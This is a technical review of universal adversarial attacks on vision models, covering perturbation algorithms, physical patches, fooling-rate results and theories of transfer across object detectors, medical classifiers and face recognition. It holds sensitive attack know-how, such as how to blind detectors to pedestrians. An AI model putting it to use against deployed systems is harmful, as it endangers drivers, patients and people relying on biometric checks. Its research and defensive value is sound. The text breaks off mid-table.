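# Universal adversarial attacks on object detectors, medical imaging, face recognition and signature verification

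## What is a universal adversarial attack, and what do the attacked systems compute?

A universal adversarial attack uses one fixed pattern to make a computer-vision model fail on most images that contain it. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then reuse it on photographs, scans or street scenes that were not used to compute it. Some of these patterns, usually called universal adversarial perturbations, are faint noise spread over a whole image. Others, called adversarial patches, are visible designs confined to one region, such as a sticker, a mask or a piece of clothing.

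The idea first appeared in 2016, in work on image classifiers, programs that assign a single label such as "banana" to a photograph. Researchers have since studied adversarial attacks on systems where mistakes do more harm. Object detectors help automated cars find pedestrians and signs, medical classifiers sort scans by diagnosis, face recognition controls access to phones and buildings, and signature verification checks the handwriting on cheques and contracts. Universal attacks matter in these settings mainly because, once the pattern is made, an attacker can add it to an input without further computation or access to the model.

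### From one image to most images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an image that a neural network mislabels because of a change people hardly notice. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the network still labeled about half of the digits correctly, even though they were barely legible.

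Attackers usually find such changes from the model's gradients, the rates at which its error rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy needed only one step: shift every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that works. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the border between them. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, the border is flat, so the shortest way across runs at right angles to it:

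r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

In a deep network, the border between classes is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the border of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. When there are more than two classes, each step goes toward the nearest border. DeepFool then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the border, because the steps alone can leave it exactly on the border.

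These are all image-specific attacks. A new image means a new computation, and the attacker needs a model at hand to do it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single vector v could do the job for nearly every natural image. Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and μ for the distribution from which the images come. A universal perturbation has to meet two constraints:

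‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x ~ μ

The norm bound ξ keeps v faint. The fooling constraint requires the label to change on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, so δ = 0.2 means at least four images in five. The definition doesn't specify the new label, which may differ from image to image.

To find such a v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a set X of sample images and v = 0, and go through the images one at a time. If v already changes the label of image xᵢ, they leave v alone and move on. If it does not, they use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push that carries xᵢ + v across the decision boundary:

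Δvᵢ = arg minᵣ ‖r‖₂ such that k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ)

The algorithm adds this push to v. If the sum exceeds the norm bound, the algorithm projects it, replacing it with the nearest vector within the bound. When the bound limits the largest change to any one pixel, projection clips each pixel change to the limit, so a change of 13 under a limit of 10 becomes 10. After each pass through X, the algorithm measures the share of images whose label changes when v is added, and it repeats the passes until that share exceeds 1 − δ.

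The procedure is greedy. A push that suits one image can spoil the effect on an earlier one, and clipping can undo part of the push, so one pass may well not be enough. The procedure accepts any universal perturbation v within the bound, not just the smallest. Shuffling the images produces a different v. Five shuffles against the network GoogLeNet gave five perturbations that looked alike but were nearly at right angles as vectors, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

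### The 2016 results, and how to read them

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 images not used to compute them. With a maximum pixel change of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the label on 78 to 94% of the test images, depending on the network. They also tested each perturbation on the five networks not used to compute it.

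| Network behind the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while a random vector of the same overall size changed about 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. Retraining a network on perturbed images brought only a mild improvement.

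As attacks, these results are now history. The 2016 algorithm is slow because it handles one image at a time, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, point out. Most later methods drop DeepFool and treat v much as if it were a set of network weights. They take a batch of images, compute the average loss (the training measure of error) with v added, and move v in the direction that raises it:

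maximise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the label the model gives the clean image, so the attacker does not need correct labels. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached an average fooling rate of 95.9% on five networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 method with the same pixel limit and number of images. All five, however, are convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Many newer vision models are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which perturbations made for convolutional networks showed limitations against transformers.

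Such numbers depend on the norm bound, which limits the size of the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ₂ norm is the length of the whole vector of changes, so it allows a large change in one place if the rest stays small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the bound ξ to 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ₂. Average image norms are about 250 and 50,000, so both bounds are about 4% of the norm of a typical image. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) gives its bound as a percentage of this kind, 4% for skin photographs and chest X-rays and 6% for retinal scans. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) and *LAMP* (2026), which both attack models that link images with text, allow each pixel value to change by up to 12. These differences are modest, but a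 fooling rate at 12 is not directly comparable with one at 10.

Universal perturbations are also larger than those made for a single image. DeepFool's single-image perturbations had an average ℓ₂ norm of 0.27% of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. A universal perturbation at 4% is about fifteen to twenty times larger and still fails on some images. At 4%, it is still small enough to be hard to see.

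Papers define the fooling rate differently. In the 2016 definition, it is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds v, whether or not the original label was right. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define it as the share of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction. GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of clean ImageNet images in the DeepFool experiments, so a perturbation of zero would score 0% under the 2016 definition and about 31% under the 2021 definition. From here on, "fooling rate" refers to the 2016 definition.

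### Universal across what?

Universality across images, the 2016 sense, means that one pattern v works on most images from some distribution. A pattern that works on holiday photographs may not work on X-rays, which come from a different distribution. Akhtar and colleagues also list a narrower "label-universal" attack, which works on all images of one class and is not meant to work on others.

Some papers also use "universal" to mean success across models. Szegedy and colleagues called their adversarial examples "somewhat universal" in 2013 because examples made for one network often misled another, although each was computed for a single image. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) likewise describes universal perturbations as ones that affect many model architectures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claimed that their perturbations work across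 both images and models, and called them "doubly universal". In their results, success across models seems much weaker than success across images, since GoogLeNet's perturbation fooled every other network on fewer than half of the images. Transfer is the clearer term for success on another model. It matters most to an attacker who cannot choose the victim model. As *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, an attacker who fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing car runs.

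In face recognition, a pattern is universal if it works for more than one person. *Adversarial Mask* (2021) presents such a pattern, printed on a fabric face mask that different people can wear. Sharif and colleagues demonstrated adversarial eyeglass frames in 2016 that worked in the physical world and could impersonate a chosen person, but *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) notes that the frames were fitted to one attacker's face and assumed a fixed orientation.

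A pattern is universal across viewpoints if it keeps working as distance, angle, lighting or placement changes. This does not make it universal across images or objects. For example, a sticker designed for one stop sign might fool a detector from twenty camera positions but have no effect on another stop sign.

### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture and the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but studying white-box attacks shows how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can send the model images and see its outputs, either as confidence scores or only as labels.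 NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure comes from image-specific attacks. Other black-box attackers never query the target. They compute the attack on a surrogate model that they know fully and rely on it transferring to the target. Partial knowledge is called "grey-box" access, though Akhtar and colleagues prefer to count it as a restricted form of white-box access.

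Huang and colleagues compute one perturbation on many surrogate models together. They call a test white-box if the victim is one of the surrogates and black-box otherwise. By that rule, the middle column of the table above is white-box and the right-hand column is black-box. In a universal attack, knowledge of the model matters only while the attacker computes the perturbation, and whoever uses it later needs none.

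The 2016 algorithm needs sample images, but "data-free" methods do without the original training set. The earliest, from 2017, uses no images and instead increases the activity at each of the network's layers. It fooled GoogLeNet on 56% of images and VGG-16 on 47%, according to figures collected in a 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues. A later method that uses artificial images reached 88% and 89%. Keeping training data private is therefore weak protection. This also applies to hospitals, since *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports working perturbations computed from ordinary photographs.

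An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack must produce an output that the attacker chose. The 2016 perturbations were untargeted, although they pushed most images towards a few "dominant labels" that nobody had picked in advance. For models that turn images into embeddings (lists of numbers used to compare images), Huang and colleagues define both goals in terms of similarity. The untargeted attacker looks for the v that makes f(x + v) as dissimilar as possible to f(x), averaged over many images x. The targeted attacker makes f(x + v) as similar as possible to one fixed embedding, in their case the embedding of a sentence the attacker chose.

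Targeted success rates need a baseline, because some images would have received the target label anyway. Hirano and colleagues found that, without any attack, about 25% of their retinal scans and 50% of their chest X-rays received a given target label, and about 65% of their skin photographs were labelled as an ordinary mole. A targeted success rate of 70% would therefore indicate a strong attack on the retinal scans, but almost no effect on the skin photographs if the target were an ordinary mole.

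Face and signature systems have their own pair of goals. Evasion means escaping recognition, and impersonation means passing as someone else. (NIST uses "evasion" more broadly, for any attack that alters the inputs of a finished model.)

### Digital noise and physical patches

A faint perturbation is normally a digital attack. The attacker changes the pixel values somewhere between the camera or scanner and the model, which requires access to the data path, such as a compromised device or an upload form that accepts any file. A physical attack doesn't require this access, because the attacker changes the scene before the camera captures it.

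Brown and colleagues built the standard physical version. Their patch p replaces a small part of the image outright, with no limit on how much the pixels there may change, and they optimise it for a target label ŷ averaged over images x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling:

maximise E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Averaging over x makes the patch universal across scenes, and averaging over l and t makes it work in many positions. In the demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result, because the network was one of the five used to make the patch. The sticker also had some effect on another developer's phone app,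 but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Not every patch attack is a physical attack. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, describes a second patch attack from the same period as working only in the digital domain. A high success rate for a patch pasted into image files does not establish that a printed copy would still work at a distance, in glare or with a cheap camera.

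### What the four systems output

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the system normally discards boxes with low scores. To hide a pedestrian, an attack has to lower the score of every box that covers the pedestrian. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) therefore builds its objective from the sum of the class confidences over all detections in an image. NIST considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers because the attack must succeed on several boxes of different sizes at once. A detector's output has no single label to change, so researchers mostly report the drop in mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy score that counts both missed and false boxes.

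A medical image classifier returns one diagnosis label from a short list. The networks that Hirano and colleagues tested classify images as one of seven kinds of skin lesion, one of four retinal conditions, or either pneumonia or no pneumonia. The classifiers in the 2016 experiments also return one label, so the same definition of fooling rate applies.

Face recognition usually works without a fixed list of labels, because new people keep enrolling. A network maps each face image to an embedding and is trained to place pictures of the same person close together. To verify an identity, the system compares the new embedding with a stored one and accepts the person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An evasion attack pushes the similarity below that threshold, and an impersonation attack pushes the similarity to someone else's embedding above it. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance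 rate, the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, but makes evasion easier.

Offline signature verification starts from a scanned image of a finished signature. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) attacks systems in which a feature extractor turns the scan into a list of numbers. A separate small classifier for each writer then computes a score from those numbers and accepts or rejects the signature. An attack can get a genuine signature rejected (Type-I) or a forgery accepted (Type-II). Hafemann and colleagues computed each attack for one signature image, so none is universal across signatures or writers.

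## Why does one pattern work on images it was never computed on?

The 2016 perturbations changed the predicted labels for most of a set of 50,000 photographs that were not used to compute them. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Deep networks resemble linear classifiers in some ways, but their curved decision boundaries also matter.

### A linear example

Take a classifier that computes a score f(x) = w·x from 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02, about 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 changes add up:

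w·v = −10,000 × 0.0002 = −2

If the attacker picks the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller, even though the pattern is just as faint.

Since f(x + v) = f(x) + w·v and w·v does not depend on x, the pattern lowers the score of every image by 2, including images the attacker has never seen. Cat images with scores below 2 are now classified as dogs, and dog images are still classified as dogs. If half the images are cats, v can fool the classifier on at most half of the images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. To fool it on the dog images, the attacker would have to subtract v, and a single fixed pattern can't be added to some images and subtracted from others.

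The hundredfold advantage over random signs is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size. For this reason, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) names high dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples in linear classifiers.

### Boundaries around different images

If a pattern made the classifier assign every image to one of 1,000 equally common classes, only 0.1% of the images would still be classified correctly. The attacker's difficulty is that the shortest way out of a class differs from image to image, because each pair of classes has its own border and a deep network's borders are curved.

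In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary differs from image to image. For each of a set of validation images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label. That perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. They scaled these vectors to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fall slowly if the columns are random, but only one is above zero for a two-class linear classifier, because all the columns lie on one line. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so most of its vectors lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

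If that subspace matters, a random vector from it should fool the model on many images. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled it on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the optimised perturbation of the same length. Shared directions therefore explain part of the effect but leave much of it unexplained.

The 2017 paper turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the directions to the boundary all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v with

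‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / δ

that changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images if the attacker may either add or subtract it. (Here e is the constant 2.718.) Random noise would need a length of about √d, where d is the dimension of the whole image. A linear classifier with L classes has m of at most L − 1, which is usually tiny compared with d. In deep networks, however, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that the bound is then too loose to explain such small perturbations.

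The second model adds curvature. If the decision boundary near an image is flat, moving parallel to it never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image, like the wall of a round tower seen from inside, a sideways move soon reaches it. A boundary that bends this way is "positively curved". When the boundaries near many images bend around them along the same directions, one vector can move most of those images out of their classes.

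To find such directions, the 2017 team averaged the boundary's second derivatives at 100 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network. Random vectors from the most positively curved subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. These vectors were a fifth as long as random noise would have to be to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors drawn only from the subspace of shortest directions fooled the network on far fewer images.

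A subspace of working patterns would also explain why retraining helped so little in 2016. After VGG-F had trained on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%. The network may have become robust to some directions in the subspace while others still fooled it.

### Dominant labels

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of the errors that a universal pattern caused in GoogLeNet. An arrow ran from one class to another if the network labeled most images of the first class as the second when the pattern was added. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label. They suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

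Stronger perturbations can concentrate the errors on one label. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) found that the most common label took 93% of perturbed images on VGG-16 and VGG-19, 86% on ResNet-152 and 82% on GoogLeNet, but only 51% on ResNet-50 and 35% on AlexNet. A class normally receives about 0.1% of images. On both VGG networks and GoogLeNet, the dominant label was "brain coral", which the attack had not specified. When given the perturbation without any image, each of nine networks returned its own dominant label. Medical classifiers also have dominant diagnoses.

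One proposed explanation is "neural collapse", the tendency of a well-trained network to map all images of a class to nearly the same point in its last layers. A pattern that pushes one image of a class across the decision boundary would then push most of the others across too. This explanation fits how few images the attacker needs. Using one image per class instead of fifty lowered the fooling rate by less than one percentage point on each of six convolutional networks. With 32 images in total, plus randomly rotated and flipped copies, Ye and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet 87.9% of the time.

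### The perturbation as a feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that the universal perturbation acts as a strong feature for the network and the image acts as noise, even though a person sees an image with a little noise on it.

They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the lists of 1,000 class scores. A high correlation between the scores for the sum and those for one part means that this part dominates. To check this method, they first added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the scores for the sum.

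When a universal perturbation targeted "sea lion", the perturbation dominated, and the image's correlation with the sum of the two was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, but less strongly. With image-specific perturbations, the image still dominated even though its label changed. These comparisons all use one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement gives further examples.

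If images are only noise, the attacker's choice of images should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from ImageNet and three other photograph collections. On GoogLeNet, the average success rate over eight target classes was 59.9% with ImageNet and 58.9% to 60.0% with the others. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, also found little difference between ImageNet and one of those collections across many attack objectives. But white images and random noise worked less well, so photographs must contribute something that plain noise does not.

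### What separates the two accounts

Some of this evidence fits either account. In the linear example, the pattern v scores −2 on its own and is labelled "dog", the same class that all the flipped images receive. A perturbation with its own dominant label may therefore be only a push in a shared direction. The results on other photograph collections also fit either account, since the boundaries around their images may be much like those around ImageNet's.

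*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) showed that a direction that fools a network on many images can also be a feature the network uses to classify them. The experiments moved CIFAR-10 images along directions in which the network's decision boundary curves strongly. One direction, which looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, made the network classify images of all kinds as frogs. Another made it classify frogs as something else. Suppressing these directions lowers accuracy, because the network also relies on them to classify ordinary images.

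The stripes look nothing like a frog, though, and subtracting them also raised the frog score. In the linear example, subtracting v would undo the effect. If the boundary bends around the images, both adding and subtracting the pattern should work. It is harder to explain why a pattern that works by resembling a frog would work equally well when subtracted.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found better support for the feature account in two results that boundary geometry alone does not predict. They compared targeted universal and image-specific perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The most effective patches of the universal perturbations looked most like the target class, with bird shapes or the outlines of cars. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, while image-specific ones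 did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Park and colleagues then trained new networks on images in which only the added perturbation matched the label. Networks trained on image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal perturbations and 10% for chance. This suggests that universal perturbations contain some information about the class, but not much. Accuracy also dropped as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 74.5% for one image to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256.

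The feature account better explains why universal and image-specific perturbations behave so differently. The geometric account has stronger evidence on universality, because random vectors from the curved subspace fooled the classifier on most images without being optimised to resemble a class.

### Perturbations made without images

The earliest data-free method is the one that Mopuri and Garg (2017) describe in *Fast Feature Fool*. They start from random noise δ, give it to the network by itself and adjust it to solve this problem:

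minimise −log ∏ l̄ᵢ(δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ξ

Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the average activity of layer i. Because the objective multiplies the layers' activities, low activity in any one layer keeps the whole product low, so the optimisation has to raise them all. When the attacker later adds δ to a photograph, the spurious activity masks the photograph's own features. The method does use some data, since one of its two stopping rules checks the fooling rate on a small set of images.

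The data-free perturbations fooled VGG-F and CaffeNet on about 81% of images but VGG-19 on only 44%. They depended less on the training data than the 2016 perturbations did. Mopuri and Garg tested both kinds on networks of the same or nearly the same design, trained to recognise places instead of objects. On VGG-16, the fooling rate changed by 4 percentage points for the data-free perturbation and 19 for the 2016 one. On GoogLeNet, the changes were 6 and 25 points.

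Photographs still help considerably. Using an unrelated photograph collection, Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of images, compared with 47.1% for the data-free Fast Feature Fool, though part of the gap may come from the two methods' different objectives. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) tries to replace the missing photographs with the perturbation itself. Dominant labels appear in data-free attacks too, which suggests that the perturbation already has image-like content, so the method adds random noise to it and draws artificial training images from the result.

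### Why perturbations transfer between models

In the 2016 experiments, the perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network more than half the time, while the fooling rate for some other pairs was nearer 40%. Transfer also depended on direction. VGG-19's perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 57.2% of images, while CaffeNet's fooled VGG-19 on 39.9%.

Ye and colleagues' stronger perturbations transfer better between some convolutional networks, but hardly at all from those networks to the transformer DeiT-B. The columns give the fooling rate on each victim model.

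| Perturbation computed on | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.5% | 49.3% | 13.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.1% | 49.0% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.1% | 95.5% (same network) | 14.4% |
| DeiT-B | 56.7% | 32.7% | 85.6% (same network) |

The geometric explanation is that networks share some of their curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the curved subspaces of two CIFAR-10 networks partly overlapped, and that directions computed on CaffeNet were also mostly positively curved for VGG-16.

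A perturbation that fools several networks need not push them toward the same class. When Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" perturbation on GoogLeNet, it fooled four other networks on 35 to 53% of images, but those networks classified less than 0.4% of images as sea lions. The target class transferred to any extent only between the two VGG networks, at a rate of 44.5% one way and 13.7% the other. If the perturbation is a feature, it is mostly one that only the original network or a similar one classifies as a sea lion.

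Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain transfer by what networks compute. Two networks can have different internal representations and still give the same output for every input:

f(x) = w·φ(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the first network's representation, and Q is an invertible matrix that converts between the two networks' representations. Any change to x affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly, but a change made directly to the internal representation generally does not. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√H of the effect on the first.

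Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. They aimed each perturbation at a chosen target class and computed it from 20 images of a single class, so it was universal only in a narrow sense. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to compute them, while perturbations of inner layers rarely transferred. Unlike the sea lion, even the target class carried over, which makes sense if these near-identical networks had learned almost the same function. The theory does not explain why networks of different designs agree on perturbed images as often as they do.

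Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a possible reason. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different concepts then overlap, and a push along one also moves others. In a small linear network that first compresses its input with a matrix W, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is

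δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. As in the linear example, the image does not appear in the formula. One pattern therefore serves every image for a given pair of classes, although Stevinson and colleagues computed their attacks one image at a time.

They trained such networks from different random seeds and varied how inputs for different classes occurred together. When the inputs occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern of co-occurrence across all classes made the networks' arrangements nearly identical, and transfer rose to 98%. When a network had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

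*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, based on experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18. Neither work shows that superposition is the main cause in full-sized networks. Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer rates on small networks of a single design, so those rates can't explain why ResNet-152's perturbation fools VGG-16 six times as often as it fools DeiT-B.

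## How can one faint perturbation blind an object detector?

A universal perturbation has to remove every box around every object to blind an object detector, even though the number, size and position of the objects differ in each new image. Researchers have computed single patterns that hide most objects in most images, and others that add false objects or slow the system down.

### Several boxes for one object

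YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, produces a fixed number of candidate boxes for an image of a given size. Each candidate has a position, a score for each class and an "objectness" score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The detector multiplies the objectness by the highest class score and discards candidates for which the product is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often cover the same object, so most detectors apply non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. NMS sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes all boxes of the same class that overlap it too much. It repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted every box.

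Suppose three boxes cover one pedestrian, with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first box and deletes the other two. If an attack pushes only the first box's confidence below 0.5, NMS keeps the one at 0.81 instead, and the detector still finds the pedestrian. To hide the pedestrian, the attack has to push all three confidences below 0.5.

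The required change is easiest to see in logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A confidence p corresponds to the logit ln(p / (1 − p)), so the three boxes have logits of 2.44, 1.45 and 0.41, and the threshold has a logit of 0. The attack therefore has to lower the strongest box's logit by more than 2.44. With a threshold of 0.25, a common default for YOLO, the reduction would have to exceed 3.54, so the choice of threshold affects how strong an attack looks.

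### Suppressing every box

Li, Zhang and Huang (2021), in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, introduced an algorithm called Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS). Like the 2016 algorithm for classifiers, it starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. For each image Iᵢ, it looks for an extra perturbation vᵢ that leaves the detector with nothing to report. In a slightly simplified form, it solves

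minimise Σₙ P(rₙ | Iᵢ + v + vᵢ) + ‖v + vᵢ‖

where rₙ is a detection in the perturbed image and P is the confidence of its most likely class. The algorithm solves this by gradient descent from vᵢ = 0 and uses the result to update v, which has to stay within a norm bound. The sum covers all current detections, so if a weaker box replaces the strongest one, its confidence enters the sum at the next step. The original objective also raises the probability of "background", a class that some detectors do not have.

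The simplified version comes from *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, which tested U-DOS on five categories that matter for driving. Teli and Oh attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, on images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They kept only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the category before the attack, so that images where it already found none would not count as successful attacks. For each category, they computed a separate perturbation that changed pixel values by at most 10.

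They used two measures from the original U-DOS work. The "image-level blind degree" is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, here with a confidence above 0.7. The "instance-level blind degree" is the average number of objects it still finds per image. Despite the names, lower values mean a blinder detector.

A single perturbation blinded the detector to its target category in most images when the target was cars, trucks, traffic lights or stop signs, but not when it was people. As the allowed perturbation grew, people were the most resistant category, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. The ranking changed when Teli and Oh instead increased the number of optimisation rounds, with stop signs becoming the second most resistant category on the image-level measure. The first ranking nearly follows the amount of training data, from 64,115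 samples for people to 1,734 for stop signs, so it may mainly reflect how well the detector had learned each category.

Faster R-CNN's two stages offer a more direct target. Its region proposal network marks areas likely to contain an object, and the second stage classifies only those areas. Wu, Huang and Gao (2019), in *G-UAP*, computed a universal perturbation that makes the first stage classify objects as background. The attacker doesn't have to choose a false label for each object or know how many objects the image contains. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the procedure as lowering the confidence of foreground objects and raising that of the background across a batch of images. Wu and colleagues found that the attack was effective on three detectors and two datasets and transferred between models.

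An earlier attack by Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) also targets region proposal networks. It aims to degrade detectors "universally", meaning across the many detectors that contain such a network, but each perturbation is made for a single image.

### The price of using one pattern

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, made universal and image-specific attacks on the same detectors, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Training adjusts a detector's weights until its output matches the correct boxes, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the output matches a false answer, in this case "no objects". They built up the universal perturbation over 12,800 training images. The table gives mean average precision on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, and on COCO. YOLOv3-D and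 YOLOv3-M are versions of YOLOv3 with different feature extractors, and SSD is another one-stage detector.

| Dataset and detector | No attack | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv3-D | 83.4 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| VOC, YOLOv3-M | 72.5 | 0.6 | 20.4 |
| VOC, SSD300 | 78.1 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| VOC, SSD512 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 46.2 |
| COCO, YOLOv3-D | 54.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

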